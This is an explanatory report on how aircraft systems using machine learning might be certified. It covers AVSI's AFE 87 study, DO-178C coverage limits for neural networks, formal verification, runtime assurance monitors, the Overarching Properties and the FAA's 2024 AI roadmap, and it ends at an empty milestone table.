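# The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, the FAA and the SAE G-34 standard for machine learning in aircraft

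## What is AVSI, and why does machine learning not fit existing certification methods?

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) is a research cooperative at Texas A&M University. Its members are aircraft makers, avionics suppliers and government agencies, which share the cost of research on common problems. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) was one of the first industry studies of how an aircraft system with machine learning could be certified. Machine learning software gets its behavior from training on examples, while a conventional program follows rules that a programmer writes. Staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, worked on the study. The FAA issued its own roadmap for artificial intelligence in 2024, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing ARP6983, a standard for machine learning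 in aviation.

All of this work responds to a mismatch between machine learning and the accepted way of showing that aircraft software is safe. That method assumes that somebody wrote down what the software must do and that an engineer can point to the code that does it. Neither assumption fully holds for a trained model.

### A cooperative with its regulator among the members

AVSI is a center of the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES), an engineering research agency. It started in 1998 with only US companies as members. According to TEES's *Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute increases its presence in Europe* (2013), the US Department of Defense and the FAA joined in 2003, Airbus in 2008 and Embraer in 2011. AVSI now lists ten full members: Airbus, Boeing, Collins, the Department of Defense, Embraer, GE, Honeywell, Saab, Safran and Thales.

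According to AVSI's *Membership Types*, full members pay $25,000 a year, vote on the Executive Board and can initiate projects. Associate members, such as Garmin and the airline association IATA, pay a surcharge of $7,500 for each project they join and have no vote. Liaison members, which include the FAA and NASA, must be government bodies or non-profits invited by the board. They pay the same surcharge, up to $25,000 in a fiscal year, and can recommend and join projects but have no vote.

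Anyone at a member organization can propose an idea. As AVSI describes the process, a research committee reviews it, the Executive Board decides whether it suits the cooperative, and each member then chooses whether to join. Those that join split the cost equally and each send one person to the committee that runs the project. AVSI's *COTS Assurance Methods* gives the cost of a 2011–2013 project on off-the-shelf electronics as $55,000 per participant and $495,000 in total, which makes nine shares. AVSI calls a project an "authorization for expenditure", which is what AFE stands for in AFE 87.

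The closest precedent for the machine learning study is a project on commercial microprocessors that ran from 2004 to 2010. Modern chips use caches and pipelines that make their timing hard to predict, and the industry's hardware standard, DO-254, did not suit them well. AVSI's *Microprocessor Evaluations* lists the project's tasks, which included documenting where DO-254 fell short, providing input for FAA policy, and validating a "safety net" method for chips whose behavior is not deterministic. Each participant paid $109,132. The FAA later published a handbook on choosing and evaluating microprocessors, which was based on AVSI's projects, according to its abstract. This is at least one documented case of AVSI research leading to an FAA publication, although the handbook provides research information and is not binding.

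A better-known project concerned radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground. They operate around 4,300 MHz, and in March 2020 the US telecommunications regulator cleared the sale of nearby frequencies, 3,700 to 3,980 MHz, for uses that included 5G phone networks. AVSI measured how commercial altimeters responded to 5G-like signals, and the aviation standards body RTCA used the measurements in a wider analysis. As the dispute over the new networks intensified, AVSI (2021) published the test procedures and anonymized raw data so that third parties could check the findings. The FAA took part in this project too.

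The FAA is a liaison member of AVSI, and it both funds and takes part in AVSI projects. TEES's *Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute signs MOA with Federal Aviation Administration* (2014) dates the liaison membership to 2003 and reports the renewal of a memorandum of agreement that authorized funding for FAA participation in AVSI projects for another five years. That wording suggests the money pays for the agency's place in particular projects rather than for the institute as a whole. The acknowledgements of AVSI's machine learning report list seven FAA staff among the project members, along with people from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and others.

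An AVSI report is still not FAA policy. The agency has its own ways of issuing policy, and seven names in the acknowledgements don't amount to its approval. But the arrangement is slightly odd, because AVSI advertises itself to companies as a way to address regulators with "a unified industry voice", while the main US regulator takes part in the same projects. TEES justified this in 2014 by saying that certifiers would come to understand new technologies during their development. That seems reasonable, but it means that ideas can pass in both directions between AVSI and the FAA, and anyone tracing influence between them has to allow for this.

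### From the rule to the line of code

US airworthiness standards for airplanes and helicopters, as AVSI quoted them in 2020, require that equipment, systems and installations "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions". That wording may be out of date for large airplanes, since an FAA final rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers the relevant section, § 25.1309.

A rule this broad does not tell engineers how to meet it. Industry standards provide that detail, and regulators recognize them as means of compliance, or acceptable methods for showing that a design meets the rule. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as layers, with the legal objective on top and the detailed standards beneath. The standards are not compulsory in principle. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular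 that accompanies the large-airplane rule, describes its methods as acceptable but not the only ones. An applicant may propose another method, but must persuade the agency that it is as good.

Four documents carry most of the load:

| Document | Subject | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4761 | Safety assessment | Finds the hazards and rates how severe each one is |
| ARP4754 | Aircraft and systems | Turns severity into assurance levels and governs system development |
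| DO-178C | Software items | Sets the development and verification work for each level |
| DO-254 | Electronic hardware items | Does the same for hardware |

Before choosing any hardware or software, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed or malfunctioned. The answer determines the function's design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw give emergency lighting as an example of a level A function and ordinary cabin lighting as an example of level D. Engineers then design an architecture and assign an item level to each piece of software or hardware in it. That level can depend on how much redundancy surrounds the item. AFE 87 used ARP4754A and ARP4761, which have since been replaced by ARP4754B and ARP4761A.

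The level determines how much work is required. The demands range from very heavy at level A to light at level D, where the FAA does not require the use of its circular on airborne electronic hardware.

The level does not produce a failure rate for software. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. Safety assessments therefore treat software qualitatively. AVSI points out that they rest on an implicit assumption that a sufficiently rigorous process keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard. For conventional software, the process has been good enough.

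Two techniques support that confidence. One is traceability, which links each requirement for the aircraft to more detailed requirements for a system, then for an item, and finally to particular lines of code or parts of a circuit. An engineer can follow these links down to check that every requirement has an implementation, and up to check that every part of the implementation helps meet a requirement.

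Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and see which parts of the code they exercised. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), a gap in coverage means either that a requirement is missing or that the code does something nobody specified. There are three common measures of coverage. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up.

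- Statement coverage asks whether every statement has run. One test, low with the gear up, is enough.
- Branch (or decision) coverage asks whether the decision has gone both ways. That takes a second test in which no warning sounds.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) asks for evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

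DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at level B, and MC/DC at level A. The equivalent for hardware in DO-254 is elemental analysis, which relates each element of the design to a requirement. Together with the requirements-based tests, these checks let an applicant claim both that the item does what it should and that it does nothing else.

### Where a trained network escapes the method

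A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers (the weights), adds the results, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the examples closely enough, so nobody chooses the individual numbers.

This disrupts traceability at both ends of the chain. At the upper end, part of the requirement is now in the data. AVSI gives the example of recognizing a pedestrian or a car. No engineer can write a full specification for that, so engineers use a collection of labeled pictures instead, and nothing guarantees that the collection is complete or even representative. At the lower end, an engineer can print out every weight in the network, but the weights do not describe any intended behavior, and the engineer cannot trace a given weight back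 to a requirement.

The trouble with coverage is easier to see in numbers. The following network is an invented illustration, far smaller than anything useful. Its input x is the speed at which an aircraft closes on an obstacle, in tens of meters per second. Its output y is an alert score, and the requirement is that y stays above 1.5 for every x from 1 to 8. Training has produced three neurons:

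```
h1 = tanh(2x)
h2 = tanh(2x - 8)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The activation function tanh is a smooth curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The third neuron simply subtracts.

| x | h1 | h2 | y | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | met |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | missed |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | missed |

An engineer who tests only x = 2 gets a correct answer and 100% statement coverage, because all three lines have run. The lines contain no decisions, so the stricter coverage measures require no further tests. Yet at three times that closing speed, the same lines run and produce no alert.

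If a programmer made this mistake in ordinary code, for example by leaving in a line that sets the score to zero whenever x is above 4, the test at x = 2 would never reach that line. The coverage report would flag it, and someone would have to find the requirement behind it or delete it. In the network, the mistake is in the number 8, which every test uses. A patient reader can still trace the error to the 8 when there are only three neurons, but AVSI cites a network for a simple, standard image-recognition exercise that may have 630,016 nodes, which is too many to check this way.

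A branch in the activation function changes how many test inputs are needed. The ReLU function passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, which programmers often write as an "if". If the code spells out that branch separately for each of the two hidden neurons, no single input covers both sides of both branches, but two inputs do, such as x = −1 and x = 6. (If both neurons call one shared ReLU routine, x = 2 is again enough, because it sends 4 down one side and −4 down the other.) In large networks, coverage can instead become too hard to achieve. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) concludes that full MC/DC-style coverage is trivial for tanh networks and intractable for ReLU networks. An engineer can learn little about safety from either result.

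People who have tried to apply DO-178C to real networks report the same thing. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of the code, and judges the structural coverage objectives achievable but generally not representative. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies the standard objective by objective to a network that reads airport signs. It finds no relevant metric for coverage of the network's low-level requirements and leaves structural coverage out of its scope. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also says that a single test case can reach 100%, and credits AFE 87 as an early report that documented such concerns.

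Some researchers have proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead of code, with tests to show that each neuron's activation responds independently to neurons in the layer before it. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* describes that work as complementary to its own but expresses doubt that it will bring much direct benefit. In ordinary code, testing a condition such as "gear up" both ways divides the possible situations in a way an engineer would recognize, but nobody has assigned a meaning to a single neuron. The paper favors measuring how well the test data cover the space of situations. That looks more promising, although somebody must then argue that the list of situations is complete.

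AVSI cites Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument that testing alone cannot feasibly establish the confidence that safety-critical software needs. The customary target for a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

DO-178C and DO-254 are still good at finding mistakes in the ordinary code and chips that a network runs on, so AVSI calls the current guidance necessary but insufficient. The mismatch matters less at level D, where DO-178C has no structural coverage objectives and does not require tests of low-level requirements. A modest advisory function can therefore avoid much of the problem. From level C upward, the applicant needs some other evidence that the network does what it should and nothing else.

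## What did AVSI's machine learning study find?

AFE 87's members read papers, outlined a process for developing machine learning for aircraft, and analyzed architectures that could limit the effects of a faulty model. They deliberately avoided the details of particular implementations and did not build or test a system, so their conclusions about certification are informed opinion rather than experimental evidence.

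The people giving the opinion were well placed to do so. Besides its own staff, AVSI names 44 project members from ten organizations, with Matthew Carrico of Collins Aerospace as chair. The FAA's seven outnumbered every other group except Honeywell's, and two members came from NASA. They started from four questions:

- What must an applicant show to demonstrate that a system with machine learning performs its intended function in all foreseeable conditions?
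- How can anyone determine that a training dataset is correct and complete?
- When does a model need retraining, and how much, for example after a change of sensor?
- Can a simple safety monitor work for every application of machine learning, and if not, when does it fail?

The work had three tasks: a literature search, a development process, and an investigation of safety monitors. Members reviewed over 150 papers and looked at how the car, medical and nuclear industries handle the same problem. They found plenty on algorithms but very little on verification. They concentrated on neural networks, which had the largest literature.

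### From requirements to a frozen network

AVSI's process begins with requirements, as conventional development does. For machine learning, these also have to cover the acceptable error rate, the method of training and the point at which training stops. Engineers then divide their data into three sets. Training data determine the network's weights. Test data show whether the trained network still behaves properly on examples it has not seen. Verification data stay in reserve until the finished code runs on the target hardware. The separation matters because a network can score well on its training examples by memorizing them. (AVSI is careless with the names. In one step it calls the reserved set "validation data", which machine learning engineers normally use for examples that help them choose between candidate models.)

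Next, engineers choose a type of model, such as a neural network or a decision tree, train several candidate designs, and record why they selected one. They also prune the selected model by removing the nodes that contribute least to the output. AVSI notes that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network with minimal effect, and compares it to deleting dead code. That comparison is a little generous because, unlike dead code, a pruned node had some effect, however small.

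Engineers then freeze the weights and biases, place them under configuration control and run the test data. Finally, they generate code, install it on the target hardware and run the verification data there. DO-178C and DO-254 apply to the code and hardware as usual.

How much of this is new to a regulator depends on where the learning takes place. When machine learning is used only as a design aid, there is little new to certify, because the aircraft carries no machine learning model. For example, an algorithm might tune the feedback settings of a flight control system, and engineers would then put the resulting numbers into conventional software and check them by conventional methods.

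AVSI expected most early applications in flight to use a model with fixed parameters, whose training ends before certification. For models that continue learning in service, it recommended that every update go back through training, verification and certification before it returns to the aircraft. A network that modifies itself is no longer the one the regulator approved. It may learn the wrong thing, or an attacker may manipulate it with bad data. Pilots also need the model to behave consistently, because their training and standard procedures depend on it.

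Operators could still collect data in flight and use them for the next version. AVSI describes what should happen after a model changes, but gives no rule for how much retraining a new sensor would require.

### Why a training set cannot replace a specification

AFE 87 mainly argues that, with 2020 technology, a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification. A reviewer can infer from a conventional specification how safe a system will be in untested situations, but can't infer this from a set of labeled pictures for pictures outside the set, which are practically unlimited in number. Human review is also less reliable, because changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can alter a network's output. An engineer looking through the data may therefore not see what the network is responding to.

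AVSI illustrates the danger of networks learning accidental patterns with the story of a military classifier that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because the enemy tanks were photographed on overcast days. AVSI presents the story as fact, although its footnote cites a page called "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend". Networks can certainly learn such patterns, but the story is poor evidence of this.

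A partial remedy is to require robustness, meaning that small changes in the input have small effects. For a regression network, whose output is a number, AVSI gives this condition:

```
|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖
```

Here f is the network, x is an input, Δ is a disturbance to that input, and K is the largest factor by which the network may amplify the disturbance. If K is 3 and sensor error shifts the input by at most 0.2, the output shifts by at most 0.6. A regression network can meet this condition for every possible input. K can also be too small, since a network with K = 0 gives the same output for every input.

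A classifier outputs a label, so the condition becomes that the label stays the same within some distance ε of x. No useful classifier can meet this condition everywhere, because a tiny step across the border between two classes changes the label. Engineers can only check the neighborhoods of chosen examples, so the result is only as good as the choice of examples. Neither of the two robust-training methods that AVSI reviewed guaranteed that the condition would hold even around every training example.

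The loss of confidence also affects the design of the whole aircraft system. Manufacturers protect against hardware failure by running the same software on several independent computers. This assumes that the software is sound, because every copy of a network makes the same mistakes. When AVSI called existing guidance necessary but insufficient, it was therefore referring to system design as well as the software standard. Some of the confidence that the guidance used to provide now has to come from elsewhere, and AVSI considered mathematical proof, monitoring in flight and a different form of safety argument.

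### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification aims to prove that a network has some property for every input in a stated range. AVSI's main example was Reluplex, a method for networks that use the ReLU activation function. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any one combination of these cases, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by solving the linear part first and splitting a neuron into its two cases only where it has to.

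This was enough for the experimental networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. AVSI judged the method infeasible for image networks, even for AVSI's own simple example with 630,016 nodes. Among newer tools, ReluVal ran up to 200 times as fast as Reluplex, and Neurify was 20 times as fast as ReluVal, but nobody had yet shown that these tools worked on real systems.

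Tools have improved a good deal since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems, including ACAS Xu and much larger image networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the output for a whole region of inputs at once, and divides the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. However, a typical image problem covers only one picture and small changes to it, and Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

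Two other papers give no more reason for optimism. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons. That seems about right for Reluplex and related methods, but too low for local questions like those in the competition. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concerns the more ambitious task of proving that a network makes the same decision as the policy it replaces across the entire input space, and reports no application of formal verification to that task.

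Proving that a network has certain properties does not prove that the aircraft using it is safe either. Reluplex established ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. But Bak and Tran (2022, cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, 2025) found a neural version of an early ACAS Xu prototype unsafe when they analyzed it in a closed loop, where each decision moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. NASA (2024) has since reported formal analysis of other closed-loop systems with learned components, with a case study on following a taxiway centerline.

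Formal verification is still hard to apply to camera-based landing systems. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centerline after touchdown. They used an existing network whose creators had reduced each camera image from 128 × 256 pixels to 8 × 16 so that a verification tool could analyze the network. Even after training on every lighting condition, the network's error was four to six times as large on night images as on daytime images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) concludes that formal analysis is not directly applicable to a more modern vision network, and studies the network's internal features instead. In 2026, proof is realistic for small networks with few inputs and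 for local claims about larger ones. AVSI's overall judgment therefore still holds, although its numbers are out of date.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses a trusted monitor to check a less trusted function in flight and switch to a backup when danger approaches. It can be used when nobody can prove in advance that a network is safe.

AVSI's example is a network that classifies images for an autopilot. An obvious requirement would be that it "correctly classifies images 93% of the time". A monitor cannot check that in flight. It has a picture and a label but no correct answer to compare the label with, and 93% is a statement about many pictures rather than the one in front of the aircraft. AVSI's alternative is to check the aircraft's distance from other objects, whatever the network calls them. The arrangement would work like this:

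1. Trusted sensors supply the aircraft's own position and speed and the positions of nearby objects. For other aircraft, the source could be ADS-B, the signal in which they broadcast their position.
2. The monitor, which is conventional software, calculates the distance to each object and compares it with a limit.
3. While the distance is safe, a switch passes the autopilot's commands to the aircraft.
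4. If the aircraft gets too close, the monitor operates the switch and a conventional backup takes over.

Engineers can develop the monitor, switch and backup under existing standards, at an assurance level that suits the hazard. The network may then have a lower assurance level. AVSI acknowledges that this approach verifies only that the network isn't causing harm, and does not verify the learning.

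The monitor must act early enough for the backup to keep the aircraft safe. In an invented example, an aircraft must stay at least 500 meters from an obstacle and is approaching it at 100 meters per second. If detection and switching take two seconds, the aircraft travels 200 meters before the backup takes over, so the monitor must intervene at 700 meters plus the distance needed to turn. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary interventions.

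Faulty sensors can also make the monitor fail, so it needs redundant sensors that are independent of the network's. ADS-B can't detect cranes or birds, so another detector has to find any that the camera misses.

The backup must be adequate in every situation where it might take over. A satellite can point its antenna and wait for instructions, but an aircraft on final approach can't wait. A good backup may also cost a lot. An aircraft with many monitors could have several trigger at once, so engineers must show that the responses don't interfere with each other.

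Functions that have no conventional equivalent are the hardest case, and they include many of those for which manufacturers most want machine learning. For these, AVSI suggested a monitor that compares data from inside the system with a reference model or earlier recordings. Checking every step before the next one slows the system down, while checking in the background delays detection. It is also difficult to work out which internal data indicate danger when nobody fully understands the network. Alwyn Goodloe, one of the two NASA members of AFE 87, wrote in slides for NASA that runtime assurance is not effective where the only specification is a large dataset.

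AVSI also doubted that several networks could check each other by voting, because it was unclear how to make them independent enough. Paul and colleagues still use redundancy in their runway system, where three cameras each feed a separate network. The flight management system announces a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the networks learned from similar data, they could agree on a wrong answer without triggering the alarm. The paper presents redundancy as a simple illustration and lists detecting model failures at runtime as an open question.

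### The Overarching Properties and the problem of confidence

AVSI's other suggestion was to change what an applicant has to argue. In 2014 Mike DeWalt, then the FAA's chief adviser on aircraft software, proposed an assurance method that would not depend on a particular technology. The FAA later sponsored an invitation-only workshop to reduce the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems to a small set. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, date it to December 2005, presumably a slip for 2015, since the next meetings were in April and July 2016. The group arrived at three Overarching Properties:

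- Intent: the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, judged against the needs of the stakeholders, the safety assessment and the regulations.
- Correctness: the finished system matches that description under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The applicant argues for each property with whatever evidence suits the product. This is attractive for neural networks because the applicant does not have to link each requirement to a piece of code. AVSI thought machine learning could be a great test of the approach, but warned that the properties would be as difficult to show as before. For example, an applicant would still need a representative dataset.

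There is also no agreed way to decide how convincing an argument is. AVSI cited work by Graydon and Holloway of NASA, who found no accepted, credible method for justifying confidence in such arguments. According to Daw and Holloway, the group behind the Overarching Properties tried to write criteria for judging whether a product had the properties, but abandoned the plan after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) listed the kinds of evidence that a fixed network would need in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, but left open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same argument and have no standard way to settle it.

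Trials of the method on machine learning have had mixed results. In one, on a network that monitors aircraft battery health, the researchers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. Daw and Holloway reasonably count this in the method's favor, since it exposed the gap in the evidence, but the gap remains.

Paul and colleagues had more difficulty with Innocuity, because engineers cannot identify which parts of a network no requirement calls for. They replaced it with a rule that engineers must identify every way the network could contribute to an unsafe outcome and address each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. They admit that it is hard to prove such a list complete. The FAA sponsored the work, but the paper is not FAA policy. Michael Durling of GE, one of the co-authors, had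 been a member of AFE 87.

### Four standards and a follow-on project

AVSI asked standards bodies, among which it named the G-34 committee, to consider standards for four activities:

- curating training data
- training models
- making the safety case for a system with machine learning
- using simulation and modeling to assure such systems

It also proposed to try out its own recommendations on two test cases, one regression network and one classifier. AFE 87 had no such practical test. Using both types makes sense because robustness works differently for each. Each case was to be simple enough to finish within an AVSI project but detailed enough to show whether the recommendations were useful. Participants would also have worked on how to specify the "unspecifiable", such as pedestrian recognition, and on what a "golden" dataset would look like.

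When it released the report, AVSI (2020) announced that it was developing a follow-on project. AVSI's *AFE 89* lists planned dates of July 2020 to August 2021 and one test case instead of the original two. In July 2026 the page still described the project as "in development" and invited participants, with the cost per participant and total value listed as "TBD". AVSI's *Projects* still marked it as new. The institute's news archive on machine learning contains nothing after the June 2020 announcement.

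AFE 89 probably never ran. A project that ran would have had a price, and AVSI had not published one six years after the planned start. AFE 89 could still have run privately, since the AFE 87 report became public only because that project's members agreed to release it.

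## How does the FAA plan to approve machine learning, and does its plan draw on AVSI?

The FAA plans to approve machine learning one project at a time, beginning with functions that can do little harm, and to write general policy once it has learned from several projects. The plan is in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which David Boulter, the associate administrator for aviation safety, signed on July 23, 2024. The roadmap shares several ideas with AVSI's study, but there is little evidence that the FAA took them from AVSI.

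### How the roadmap came about

*Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) reports that a subcommittee of the FAA's Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee told the agency in spring 2022 that industry needed a published, phased roadmap for guidance on machine learning. Trung Pham joined the FAA that June as its chief scientific and technical adviser on the subject. He told Adams, in *I'm Here to Learn*, that the committee asked in February 2023 what had happened to the roadmap.

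The FAA began writing its roadmap in May 2023. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, lists three internal reviews and two rounds of discussion with industry before the roadmap's release in August 2024. The FAA invited SAE, RTCA and several trade and professional associations to its technical meetings, and SAE forwarded the invitation to its members. NASA also took part. At the March 2024 meeting, Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, asked what would count as sufficient evidence that a component meets its requirements, and argued that the lack of an answer was making development uneconomic.

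Companies could already propose their own methods to the FAA, but they did not know which ones it would accept. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty kept products off the market.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 and technical guidance in December 2021. The Air Current, an aviation news service, welcomed the FAA's roadmap but judged that the agency had "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes guidance before applying it to products, while the FAA starts with products and generalizes later.

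### Seven principles

The FAA's principles are:

- Work within the existing aviation system, and depart from its rules and methods only where they prove inadequate.
- Stick to safety. The FAA has no authority over the wider social effects of AI.
- Avoid personification. Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human.
- Distinguish learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service.
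- Introduce AI incrementally and update the methods with experience.
- Gain that experience in lower-risk applications.
- Use industry consensus standards where they are suitable.

The rule against personification has a legal purpose. The FAA wants designers, maintainers and pilots to remain responsible for accidents, and if a manufacturer calls a system a copilot, people may start to think the system can be responsible. The advisory committee's human factors subcommittee agreed, but asked for new wording in a passage about avoiding "human-centric language", because in its field "human-centric" means designing for the user (Whitaker, 2025, *FAA Response to the Research, Engineering, and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC)*). In the roadmap, the FAA tells pilots not to expect AI to reason or negotiate with them, but the subcommittee thought future AI might be able to.

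Learned AI fits the existing system fairly well. The designer completes the safety work before the model enters service, and the operator then monitors it under the same program that covers the rest of the aircraft. Like AVSI, the FAA would let airlines collect data for a new version but require safety assurance for each new version. The agency admits that this limits how often a manufacturer can update a model, and it wants methods that scale the safety work to the size of the change.

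Learning AI has no finished version to approve, so the designer would have to show that the learning process stays safe or build the safety checks into the operating environment. The FAA thinks approving learning AI may require new regulations and gives it low priority. Pham compared the problem to adaptive control, in which a flight controller adjusts its own settings as conditions change. Engineers examine the rule that makes the adjustments, because some adaptive controllers fluctuate too badly to use. Pham said the FAA was studying learning algorithms in the same way but had reached no clear conclusion.

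The preference for low-risk uses applies to both the aircraft and the function. Society accepts more risk from an experimental aircraft or a small drone than from a scheduled airline flight, so the same function can need less assurance on those aircraft than on an airliner. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. It would begin with functions whose failure has only minor effects on larger aircraft. Experience with small aircraft doesn't automatically carry over to airliners, because a thousand safe flights by a small drone are little evidence that a network meets an airliner's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failure.

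### The model first, then the code

The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they do not prescribe how a system performs its function. It does not expect the software and hardware guidance to be adequate, because engineers cannot trace a trained model's weights to requirements.

The roadmap proposes approving machine learning in two steps. The first treats the trained model as a mathematical function and assesses whether that function is acceptable. The second covers the code and hardware that compute the function, which the FAA calls "entirely traditional".

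The three-neuron alert network in the first section shows how the steps differ. At x = 4 its function gives 1.00, which is below the required 1.5. An engineer working on the second step would check that the code also gives 1.00. It does, so the implementation is correct even though the function is wrong. An engineer can catch that error only in the first step, which the accepted methods don't cover.

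Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, makes developers of the training software responsible for the learning process, developers of the model responsible for its behavior, implementers responsible for the software that goes into the aircraft, and the applicant responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft. Pham also argues that engineers should verify an item the same way regardless of how they developed it. An applicant therefore cannot rely mainly on a good training process and has to produce evidence about the finished model. The FAA's objection to the draft SAE standard comes from the same view.

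### The Recommended Cruise Level function

The best-documented case of the FAA's approach is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the best altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice.

Collins could have offered this function without machine learning. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that Collins wanted to test the certification path and that the work with the FAA took more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

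According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings used in training
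- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment). The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but this did not reduce the assurance required of it.

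In the issue paper, the FAA approves a method of showing compliance, not a product. This is still an achievement, because it shows that the FAA and a manufacturer can agree on evidence for a neural network without a new regulation or a finished industry standard.

But it is almost the easiest case available, because at level D Collins did not have to solve the structural coverage problem, and the conventional algorithm presumably gave Collins a correct answer for any input it wanted to test. The FAA names three common uses of AI in aviation: efficiently replacing equations that are slow to solve, as this network does, recognizing features in an image, and understanding the aircraft's surroundings. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct answer for every image of a runway, so an applicant using the Collins method for image recognition would lack its best source of evidence. Bezzecchi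 and colleagues also give no error rates or numbers of test cases, which makes it hard for another applicant to judge how much evidence was enough.

### Six characteristics of a trained model

In its technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to address, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for a tool that calculates the best cruising altitude from the aircraft's weight and the air temperature.

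| Characteristic | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the modeling data | Wrong by 100 feet on average |
| Behavior | What the model outputs inside its design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The altitude it gives for an aircraft heavier than the permitted maximum |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Wrong by 150 feet on average on new flights |
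| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Within 400 feet on 99% of new flights |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | 20 feet for an extra 100 kilograms |
| Data completeness | Whether the modeling data cover all valid inputs | No gaps in the range of weights and temperatures |

For each system, the applicant would set requirements for these characteristics and provide evidence that the deployed model meets them. Sensitivity is the quantity AVSI proposed to limit with the factor K. In the illustration, K would have to be at least 0.2 feet per kilogram.

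Data completeness is the hardest to show. If an engineer divides each of the tool's two inputs into 20 ranges, there are 400 combinations to cover, which is manageable. Ten inputs would produce 20^10 combinations, or about ten trillion, and a camera image has thousands of inputs. Pham told Adams that the data have to be complete but "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement". Adding more data does not necessarily help, because too many examples from one part of the domain can bias the model toward that part.

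The FAA's definition of unintended behavior covers only inputs from outside the design domain, although a network can also go wrong inside the domain, between the examples in its data. The applicant would have to catch those mistakes through the expected error, which is an average and can easily hide a rare but dangerous mistake.

### Which milestones the FAA has met

The FAA intended to develop policy from projects like the one with Collins. It would settle individual cases in issue papers, write position papers that generalized from several issue papers about the same use, and publish advisory circulars once the policy was stable and other regulators agreed with it. The roadmap gave dates for most of this.

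| Planned item | Planned date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
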